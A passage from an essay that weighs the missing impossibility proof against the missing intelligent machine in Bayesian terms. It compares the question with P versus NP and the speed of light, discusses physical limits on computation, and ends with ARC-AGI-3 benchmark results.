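Yet people often reason this way and are right. In *You look but do not find*, Brown and Key (2019) describe someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books and concludes that the keys are not there. Astronomers similarly concluded that Vulcan, a planet that might have explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit, did not exist, because they kept looking and never found it. Both conclusions assume that the search would probably have succeeded if there had been something to find. Someone who glanced at the bookshelf in the dark would have almost no evidence that the keys were not there.

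Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, discusses many everyday cases in which such arguments are reasonable, as well as abuses of them, including the Salem witch trials. Some accusers there said that the spirits of the accused were tormenting them, although nobody else could see these spirits. Nobody could disprove this, but that was no evidence of guilt, because nobody could have disproved it even if the accused were innocent.

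According to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, the usual view is that an argument from ignorance works if "p would be known to be true" whenever p was true. But a search can provide some evidence even if it isn't certain to succeed. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the argument's strength as a matter of probability, and hold that the textbook fallacies are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. For example, passing a safety test is good evidence that a drug is safe if the test detects 90% of harmful drugs, but very weak evidence if it detects 5% of them, although the argument has the same form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this approach to other supposed fallacies, such as circular arguments.

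The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true. In one of his examples, palaeontologists have only a 1% chance of finding fossils of a particular intermediate species if it existed. Their failure to find any then has a probability of 0.99 if the species existed and 1 if it did not. The ratio is 0.99, so the failure is extremely weak evidence that the species did not exist.

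At the other extreme, a search can be so thorough that its failure amounts to a proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. At first, the failure to find a shorter route was only weak evidence that none existed. Over the next fourteen months, researchers used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer to rule out every shorter route. Nobody can search for an impossibility proof that thoroughly, because a proof can be any length.

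### The calculation

Let *d* be the chance that an accepted impossibility proof would exist by now if machine intelligence were impossible. If machine intelligence is possible, there can be no correct proof that it is impossible, and for simplicity we can assume that experts would not accept an incorrect one. Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, then says that

P(possible | no proof) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)],

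where *p* is the probability that machine intelligence is possible before we take the missing proof into account. With a starting probability of 50%, the results are as follows:

| *d* | Calculation | Probability that machine intelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) | about 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) | about 91% |

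An example with 200 imaginary civilisations shows where the middle figure comes from. Machine intelligence is possible in 100 of them and impossible in the other 100. If *d* is 0.5, 50 of the 100 where it is impossible have a proof. That leaves 150 without one, and machine intelligence is possible in 100 of those, or 67%.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who begins at 10% reaches only 53% even if *d* is 0.9. If *d* is 0, because nobody could have found a proof, the lack of one doesn't change the probability.

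The proof has to be an accepted one because journals sometimes publish proofs that do not work. One published article claimed to prove that a well-known problem has no fast method. In *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”* (Allender and Williams, 2026), two complexity theorists object that the article makes an unjustified assumption about all possible methods.

Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove a more general result in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*. They consider someone who does not know how many good arguments for a hypothesis exist. They assume that the more such arguments there are, the more likely the hypothesis is to be true and the more likely people are to have found one. Under these assumptions and two technical conditions, finding no argument makes the hypothesis less probable.

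In their approach, *d* is the chance that a proof exists, given that machine intelligence is impossible, multiplied by the chance that people would have found the proof by now if it exists. If the first is 40% and the second is 50%, *d* is only 0.2, and the missing proof raises the probability that machine intelligence is possible from 50% to about 56%.

### What the chance of a proof could be

Brewer points out in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. He thinks this can be justified because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses, such as whether something destroyed the evidence. We can likewise ask why there is no impossibility proof, and the possible answers suggest different values of *d*.

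One reason to choose a high value is that mathematicians have proved many problems undecidable, meaning that no Turing machine can solve them in every case. They usually do this by showing that a machine that solved the new problem could also solve the halting problem. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of square tiles with coloured edges, whether copies of the tiles can cover an infinite floor so that touching edges match. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. If some exactly defined intellectual ability were uncomputable, mathematicians might well have proved that too.

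But a list of successes does not show how often mathematicians succeed, because it leaves out the uncomputable functions that nobody has yet proved uncomputable. Undecidability theorems show that no Turing machine can compute a function, but critics also need to show that people can compute it.

People may also lack the concepts that a proof requires. Gasarch's blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives the example of trisecting an angle. For a long time, he writes, people "knew" that the construction was impossible but had no idea what a proof could look like. Their failure to find one was therefore no evidence that the construction was possible. Logicians were in the same position with undecidable problems before they defined "effective method", and we may be in that position now with intelligence.

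If intelligence is computable but intractable, *d* is probably low, because it is very hard to prove that a problem has no fast method. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding a group of people in a large network who all know one another. Gasarch had suggested to him a bizarre method that calculates a list of numbers from the network and compares the ones in prime-numbered positions. It does not work, but a proof that the problem is hard would have to rule out this method and infinitely many equally strange ones. Fortnow added that nobody could yet prove even that satisfiability, the problem of finding a row of a truth table in which a formula is true, cannot be solved in about *n*² steps.

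A reader replied that the halting theorem also rules out infinitely many methods, yet has a simple proof. Another answered that ruling out every method is much easier than ruling out only the fast ones. The halting proof constructs a program that does the opposite of what a supposed method predicts. Complexity theorists have shown that this technique cannot by itself settle whether the problems Fortnow had in mind have fast methods.

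Such proofs may be getting easier to find. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (tables of numbers) in roughly *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps. Gasarch thought 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He reports that OpenAI proved it within weeks, for methods built from basic arithmetic operations. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced proofs of an algebraic version of the claim that some problems have no fast methods. If AI systems keep making people better at finding such proofs, *d* will rise, and the lack of an impossibility proof for machine intelligence will become stronger evidence.

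However, a proof can exist long before anyone finds it. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof in November 2026 that he had found with an AI system, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. During those 167 years, the lack of a proof was poor evidence that the hypothesis was false.

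There may be no proof that a practical obstacle is insurmountable. No theorem rules out running a marathon in an hour, but that is not evidence that somebody will do it. If machine intelligence is impossible only because people will never discover the right program, or never be able to afford to run it, there may be no impossibility theorem for mathematicians to prove.

These three kinds of obstacle can be combined in one estimate. The figures below are invented, and the first column of percentages assumes that machine intelligence is impossible:

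| Reason it is impossible | Chance that this is the reason | Chance of an accepted proof by now | Chance of this reason and no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is uncomputable | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| It is computable but intractable | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| There is only a practical obstacle | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last column adds up to 81%, so *d* is 0.19, and the missing proof raises the probability that machine intelligence is possible from 50% to only about 55%. It changes the relative probabilities of the obstacles more. If machine intelligence is impossible, the chance that uncomputability is the reason falls from 20% to about 5% (4/81). The missing proof is therefore stronger evidence against Lucas and Penrose than against someone who expects engineers to fail for practical reasons.

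### The missing machine

People have also failed to build an intelligent machine, and that failure is evidence against the possibility of machine intelligence. Eva and Hartmann warn that anyone who considers only one side's missing arguments will usually be guilty of "selective epistemic vision".

Suppose for now that no existing machine is intelligent in the required sense, although some researchers dispute this. Let *c* be the chance that such a machine would exist by now if machine intelligence were possible. If it is possible, there can be no correct impossibility proof, and the chance that there is also no machine is 1 − *c*. If it is impossible, there can be no machine, and the chance that there is also no proof is 1 − *d*. So Bayes's rule gives

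P(possible | no proof and no machine) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

Starting from 50%, the probability that machine intelligence is possible becomes:

| | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.1 | 50% | 64% | 90% |
| *c* = 0.5 | 36% | 50% | 83% |
| *c* = 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 50% |

When *c* and *d* are equal, the two absences cancel out and the probability doesn't change. Anyone who cites the missing proof as evidence that machine intelligence is possible therefore has to argue that a proof was more likely than a machine to have appeared by now.

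The value of *c* depends on the date. When McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth project in 1955, *c* was close to 0, because computers were new and extremely slow. No supercomputer reached Legg's rough estimate of the brain's speed until 2011. If a machine needs about that much computing power, the decades of failure before then are very weak evidence of impossibility. But *c* rises as computers improve and more people work on the problem, so continued failure would become stronger evidence that machine intelligence is impossible. This partly answers Holloway's complaint that supporters can always say the right program has not been found yet, because their confidence should fall as the failures continue.

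### Partial success

Engineers might also build a machine that matches people at many intellectual tasks but not all of them. That outcome affects the calculation if it is more likely when full success is possible than when it is not.

Suppose that *c* and *d* are both 0.3, so that the two absences cancel out. If machine intelligence is possible, there is a 30% chance of full success by now, a 60% chance of partial success, and a 10% chance of neither. If it is impossible, there is a 40% chance of partial success, which we treat as independent of whether anyone finds an impossibility proof. The chance of seeing partial success and no proof is then 0.6 if machine intelligence is possible, and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 if it is not. The probability that it is possible rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.28), or about 68%.

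The result is different if partial success is likely whether or not machine intelligence is possible. If the chance of partial success is 90% even when machine intelligence is impossible, the second figure becomes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability falls slightly, to about 49%. Partial success is therefore strong evidence only if the supposed obstacle would probably have prevented it. Lucas expected machines to reproduce any particular mind-like behaviour, so success at one task after another would hardly count against his view. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on any word sequence absent from their training data, so a machine that handles new sentences well should count much more heavily against theirs.

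### The comparison with P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is a similar case. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, where "fast" has the same meaning as in the proof about Dr Ingenia. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has evidence that a fast method can check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, because nobody has found a fast method for the hardest problems in NP or proved that there isn't one.

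Most experts take the lack of a fast method as evidence that none exists. Gasarch has polled researchers three times on whether P and NP are different. In 2002, 61% said they are, and in 2012, 83% did. In the latest poll, published in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 109 of 124 respondents (88%) said so, as did 99% of those known to have thought seriously about the problem. These figures are shares of respondents, not the probabilities they would give. Gasarch suspects that his survey software made people feel obliged to choose an answer, so the increase since 2002 may not mean that the evidence improved.

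The experts' reasoning makes sense if *c* is much higher than *d*. Here *c* is the chance that someone would have found a fast method by now if one existed, and *d* is the chance that someone would have proved by now that P and NP are different if they are. Researchers have looked for a fast method for decades, and they can start with any of thousands of problems, because a fast method for any of the hardest problems in NP would give fast methods for all the others. But they know of no promising way to prove that P and NP are different, so *d* is low. If *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.05, a starting probability of 50% that a fast method exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%.

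Gasarch's poll included a question about this difference. He asked people who believed that P and NP are different to imagine three experts telling them that someone had solved the problem, without saying what the answer was. Anyone who thinks that a fast method could turn up at any time, but that a proof of impossibility is far off, has some reason to switch sides on hearing this. Only 17 of the 89 people who answered said they would, which surprised Gasarch, who said that he would switch.

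Supporters of machine intelligence weigh the absences the opposite way when they treat the missing impossibility proof as the more important one. This is consistent with the experts' view of P versus NP only if supporters have reason to think that *d* is higher than *c* for machine intelligence. They have a fairly good reason if the supposed obstacle is uncomputability, since mathematicians have often proved problems uncomputable, while computers have been powerful enough for only a short time. Their reason is much weaker if the obstacle is intractability, because experience with P versus NP suggests that a proof could be extremely hard to find. They can also start from a higher probability, since the brain shows that matter can be intelligent, whereas nobody knows of anything in nature that solves the hardest NP problems quickly.

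Even experts can overestimate how much evidence a failed search provides. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns satisfiability for formulas that are lists of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *δ* is some fixed number greater than 0. Hundreds of papers relied on it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2016), Fortnow admitted that researchers could not be completely confident of a stronger version, but thought they were unlikely to disprove it soon.

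In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow (2026) had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. OpenAI's method takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. The method is still far too slow to show that P equals NP. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis for years and said he felt vindicated.

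A failed search is also weaker evidence if people did not search hard. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood discussed another conjecture that an AI system had disproved. She thought mathematicians had probably made less progress on it because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland, another mathematician, told the magazine that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Far more people are trying to build intelligent machines than to prove that nobody can, which is a reason to choose a lower *d* and a higher *c*.

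## The comparison with the speed of light

Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes compare it with travelling faster than light. They argue that a known law of physics rules out faster-than-light travel but no known law rules out intelligent machines, so we should not doubt the two in the same way.

Fox (2024) draws a related but narrower contrast in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Responding to people who dismiss talk of severe AI risks as "moonshine", Fox, a physicist, argued that many leading researchers worry about a catastrophe caused by AI, but not about exceeding the speed of light or breeding a talking animal. He was therefore comparing faster-than-light travel with an AI catastrophe, not with machine intelligence itself, and he appealed to researchers' opinions rather than to physics. Experts' worries are some evidence, but of a different kind from a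 law of nature.

Later in the same introduction, Fox comes closer to the usual comparison. He recalls that prominent computer scientists have often declared that machines would never do something, such as invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and that machines later did it. He concludes that such declarations are unimaginative at best, except for the claims that no machine will break the laws of physics and that no machine will compute a function that no Turing machine can. His examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out the declarations that haven't been refuted.

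Fox argues that his two exceptions amount to the same thing. If quantum mechanics governs everything, a quantum computer can simulate any physical process, and a Turing machine can run the same simulation more slowly. He therefore calls the set of computable functions a "fundamental constant of nature", like the speed of light. That goes too far, since physicists have not tested the physical Church-Turing thesis nearly as thoroughly as relativity. Still, his argument suggests that a machine that solved the halting problem would be like a faster-than-light spaceship. Nobody has shown that drafting good contracts requires an uncomputable function, so the comparison does not extend to a machine that drafts them.

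### Whatever the laws do not forbid

Deutsch has turned the comparison into a general principle. The reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quote a passage from his 2011 book in which he writes that any physical transformation, in a given time and with given resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". One of his examples, which appears in sive.rs' *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple fusion reactor. Engineers could not build one when he wrote, but physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so he concluded that building one could only be a matter of knowing how.

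In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines "possible" more exactly. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to perform it again. Every factory makes some faulty goods and gradually wears out, but producing its goods is a possible task if no law of nature prevents engineers from reducing the faults and the wear as far as they like.

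Deutsch also argues that there is no third category of things that the laws of nature allow but nobody could ever achieve. If a transformation stayed out of reach no matter what people knew, that would be a regularity in nature. According to Barnum's (2012) review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that all regularities in nature have explanations. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the transformation.

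One complaint is that the principle is a tautology, because it seems to say only that we can do something if we know how. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* replies that Deutsch's real claim is that there are no barriers to knowledge, although he does not guarantee that people will acquire any particular piece of it. This gives the principle some content, but it can still guarantee very little in practice. A lock might open only for one 100-digit number, give no sign when a guess is close, and have hidden workings. Anyone who knew the number could open the lock in a minute, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge. But someone who had to guess would have 10<sup>100</sup> possibilities to try. A device that tried a billion billion numbers a second would need up to 10<sup>82</sup> seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

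The program for an intelligent machine might be as hard to find as the number. But unlike the person with the lock, engineers can get clues about where to look next from programs that perform some tasks well.

The science journalist John Horgan doubts that people can always acquire the knowledge they need. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he agrees with the astrophysicist Martin Rees that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He points out that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch thinks that accepting such a limit is like going back to explaining nature by the whims of gods. Horgan's worry seems reasonable to me, but it casts more doubt on what we can understand than on what we can build. He says that physicists accept quantum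 mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense, and that it has given us lasers and semiconductors. People might likewise build an intelligent machine without understanding how it thinks.

A different objection, from Barnum, is that Deutsch's fallibilism (the view that our best theories may well be false) undermines some of his more confident claims. Barnum's examples come from quantum theory, but the point also affects Deutsch's principle, which is about the real laws of nature. We can check a transformation only against the laws that physicists have found so far, so one that no known law forbids might still be impossible.

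### What a known limit looks like

In Newton's physics, an object with mass *m* and speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². Doubling the speed takes four times as much energy, but no speed is out of reach. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, replaces this formula with

kinetic energy = (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas agree almost exactly. Close to the speed of light they differ enormously:

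| Speed as a fraction of *c* | *γ* | Kinetic energy as a multiple of *mc*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 6.09 |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| 0.999999 | 707 | 706 |

Each time the gap between *v* and *c* shrinks to a hundredth of its size, *γ* grows about tenfold. The energy therefore increases without limit as the speed approaches *c*, and no finite amount is enough to reach *c*. Accelerating one kilogram to 0.9999*c* would take about 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, roughly a twentieth of the electricity the world generates in a year.

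In 1964 the American physicist William Bertozzi published a direct test. He gave electrons a known amount of energy and timed them over a distance of 8.4 metres, which light crosses in 28 billionths of a second. Here are four of his measurements, with energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV) and speeds as fractions of *c*:

| Kinetic energy | Newton's prediction | Einstein's prediction | Measured speed |
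|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MeV | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 MeV | 2.42 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4.5 MeV | 4.20 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 15 MeV | 7.66 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

Bertozzi's timing could not distinguish 0.999 from 1, but it was easily precise enough to refute Newton's formula. He also stopped electrons in an aluminium disc and measured how much it heated up, which confirmed that the faster electrons had received the extra energy.

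The limit on speed comes from special relativity, a theory that has passed severe tests. The theory gives an exact figure, 299,792,458 metres a second, which a single faster particle could refute. It also explains why a more powerful engine cannot push anything past that speed.

Deutsch shows the value of such an explanation by comparing two criticisms of a perpetual motion machine. One is that the machine will fail because its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and the other is that it would violate a conservation law. Both may be true, but an inventor who has heard only the first might spend years trying to improve the axle.

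Many objections to machine intelligence are like the remark about the axle, because they identify a fault in a particular program or method. Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith tried to find something more like a conservation law, but none of them has a well-tested theory that sets a limit on how well a machine can perform and explains why that limit holds.

Even a well-tested law may rule something out only when combined with other facts. Deutsch points out that the conservation of energy does not by itself rule out perpetual motion, because a machine could supply energy for ever if its own energy could fall without limit. Ruling out perpetual motion also requires that energy have a lower limit. The Church-Turing thesis similarly needs further premises to rule out machine intelligence, and nobody has established them.

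The limit on speed also has a definite scope. In *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, Calude and Svozil (2009) say that relativity prevents anything from crossing the speed of light "from below", that is, by speeding up from a slower speed. They think nobody can rule out in advance particles that always travel faster than light, or shortcuts through curved space. But nobody has observed either, and relativity implies that some observers would see a faster-than-light signal arrive before it left. The comparison therefore works best if "faster-than-light travel" means accelerating a spaceship past *c*.

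### Limits that nobody had noticed

In 1900 someone could truthfully have said that no known law prevented an object from travelling faster than light, even though the limit existed. Nobody had noticed it in ordinary machines, because the kinetic energy of a train moving at 60 metres a second differs from Newton's prediction by only about three parts in 10<sup>14</sup>. The first signs came from experiments beginning in 1901, in which the German physicist Walter Kaufmann found that the fastest electrons emitted by radium behaved as if they had become heavier.

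A limit on machine intelligence could likewise go unnoticed if machines had never come near it. But the limit would rule out machine intelligence only if it lay below human performance, so signs of it should appear as machines approach that level.

Mathematics provides a closer parallel. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed, without good reason, that nobody would ever know what the stars were made of. Within a few decades astronomers were finding out by analysing starlight. In a 1930 speech, Hilbert said that the real reason Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem was that there are none. He was treating the lack of a known limit as a sign that none existed. Six years later Church and Turing proved that no effective method solves Hilbert's own decision problem.

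These cases show that an undiscovered law may rule something out. But how likely such a law is in any particular case depends on the other evidence, including how likely people would have been to discover it by now.

A different example is the Paris Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. To square a circle is to construct a square of the same area using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Nobody had yet proved this impossible. Johann Lambert had shown in the 1760s that π is irrational, meaning it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, but this was not enough, because √2 is also irrational and is easy to construct as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. The proof came in 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann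 showed that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The Academy's decision on perpetual motion also came before physicists established the general law of conservation of energy in the 1840s.

The Academy was right on every point, and it was reasonable to stop when it did. It said more than seventy years' experience had shown that the people who sent in solutions to the geometrical problems understood neither the problems nor their difficulty. For perpetual motion it also gave the physical reason that a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. Its decision shows that people can sensibly stop looking for something before anyone has proved it impossible. But such a decision does not prove impossibility, and it makes sense only if the record of failure is bad enough. A critic who wants to treat machine intelligence the same way has to argue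 that its record is equally bad.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made the opposite mistake to Hilbert's. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to doubt the method he knew, which was to bombard atoms with protons. So few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. After reading a report of the speech, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of another method. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of these could split another nucleus, and the number would double at each stage. The eightieth doubling would involve about 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

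Szilard did not know of an element that would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford had based his claim on the inefficiency of the method physicists were using, not on a law of physics. Anyone who calls machine intelligence impossible because today's methods have serious faults risks making the same mistake.

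Not everything that experts dismiss will soon arrive. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No law of physics forbade this either, but no controlled experiment released more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered to the fuel until December 2022. Even then, the laboratory used far more electrical energy than the reaction released. Rutherford and Bhabha were both forecasting what engineers could achieve, which the laws of physics alone do not determine.

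Calude and Svozil draw a much bolder conclusion from cases of this kind, suggesting that fundamental limits arise only from our limited imagination. They point out that nuclear reactions can turn mercury into gold, although a century earlier people would have called anyone who claimed this a quack. But the alchemists faced a real limit. An atom of mercury has 80 protons in its nucleus and an atom of gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing nuclei, so the alchemists could not have turned mercury into gold by heating and mixing, however imaginative they were. Physicists succeeded because they used nuclear reactions, which the chemical limit does not cover. Anyone who proposes a limit on machine intelligence should likewise say whether it covers all machines, all digital computers or only one way of programming them.

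### An example in nature

The main difference between the two cases is that nature contains intelligent systems but, as far as anyone knows, nothing that travels faster than light. Very distant galaxies do recede from us faster than light because the space between us is expanding, but none of them overtakes a beam of light. If human brains are purely physical systems, they prove that matter can be intelligent.

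A law against machine intelligence would therefore have to permit intelligence in brains but forbid it in computers, whereas the limit on speed applies equally to an electron, a spaceship and a bird. Deutsch uses the word "constructor" for anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a factory, a living cell or a catalyst. He argues that most laws of physics, like the limit on speed, concern only the transformation and hold for every constructor. A law of that sort could not prevent a computer from turning questions into intelligent answers without also preventing a brain from doing so.

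The critic can reply that the brain does not show that a digital computer could be intelligent, just as the Sun does not show that a power station can copy its method of fusion. A digital computer might be the wrong sort of machine to produce intelligence. This is a fair reply, and pointing to the brain is not enough to answer it.

Even given the reply, the case for the possibility of machine intelligence is much stronger than the case for faster-than-light travel. A critic who accepts that brains are physical has to identify some difference between a brain and a computer that matters for performance. Someone who doubts that a spaceship could exceed the speed of light doesn't have to explain a comparable example, because no existing vehicle travels that fast.

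The same consideration applies to Fox's other example, breeding a talking animal. This is not in the same class as exceeding the speed of light, because humans are talking animals and natural selection produced us. Breeding a talking dog may well be impractical, but no law of physics can rule out talking animals.

### How far physical limits bind machines

Computers are subject to physical limits, including the speed of light. In 2008, Legg compared the speed of signals in nerve fibres and microchip wires, but his figure for the wires, 300 million metres a second, was the speed of light in empty space. Signals in computers typically travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the wires' speed advantage from four million times to a little under three million.

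A signal moving at 75 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in two milliseconds. In that time light travels 600 kilometres. A machine the size of a large country could therefore pass a signal from one side to the other about as quickly as a brain can. Legg also compared nerve fibres, which are one micrometre wide and can carry a signal at most a few hundred times a second, with wires, which are 45 nanometres wide and can carry one four billion times a second.

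At four billion steps a second, however, the speed of light already constrains computer design. Light travels only 7.5 centimetres during each step, so the distant parts of a large computer cannot respond to one another within a single step. Designers have to divide the work so that most signals travel only a short distance.

Legg gave newer figures in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview:

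| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Speed of signals | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10<sup>7</sup> |

He concluded, as he had in 2008, that human intelligence is not the upper limit of what is possible. The figures show that people can build machines with far more physical resources than a brain, but they measure components, not intelligence. The first two rows could equally be used to argue against the machine. For example, a data centre that needed 200 megawatts to match one person would be ten million times less efficient than a brain.

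Evolution has also come close to some physical limits. In the TED talk *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, Ganguli describes how his team worked out the smallest error that any sensor could achieve with a given amount of energy, and then found which chemical sensors would achieve it. These closely resembled G protein-coupled receptors, the molecules that neurons use to detect signals from outside. So engineers may have little room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency at sensing.

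There may be more room for improvement in energy use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one binary digit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. If the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second on 25 watts, as Legg estimated, each operation uses 2.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, or about 800,000 times Landauer's minimum. The margin is smaller if each operation erases many digits, but the estimate suggests that the laws of physics do not require a thinking machine to use as much energy as a brain.

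Other limits apply to how long machines can keep improving. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that computing power cannot keep doubling at regular intervals forever, unless physicists discover new laws. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a given volume with a given amount of energy. People could spread computers through space, but no faster than light, so the volume they occupy would grow at most with the cube of the time. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion, that volume would increase eightfold, while computing power that doubled every eighteen months would increase about 10<sup>20</sup> times. This rules out endless exponential growth, but a machine does not need endless growth to match one person.

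More computing power may also not help if the world is unpredictable. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up quickly as a forecaster looks further ahead, until things become "too misty to compute" and further computation is no use. Lawrence may be right that this limits how intelligent anything can be, but the limit applies to people too, as with Landgrebe and Smith's argument about an unpredictable world.

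## What existing AI systems show

Proving that no machine can do something is hard, but a single working machine can refute the claim. The Wright brothers' first flight, a twelve-second trip in December 1903, refuted the claim that no powered aeroplane could carry a person, but it did not show that an aeroplane could cross an ocean. Likewise, a machine that performs one intellectual task refutes only the claim that no machine can perform that task.

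Someone also has to check that the result is correct, that the machine did not already have the answer, and that no person supplied the difficult part. If the claim is that the machine matches people, it must also succeed often enough. A program that solves one hard problem in ten refutes the claim that machines never solve such problems, but it could not replace a mathematician who solves five in ten.

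### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, designed a set of turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come with no instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7%, so the earlier low scores did not show that such models could never learn unfamiliar games.

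Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. News reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

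The lower figure is the right one for comparing models. But a model and its harness together are also a machine, so the higher figure counts for whether any machine can do the task. With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines.

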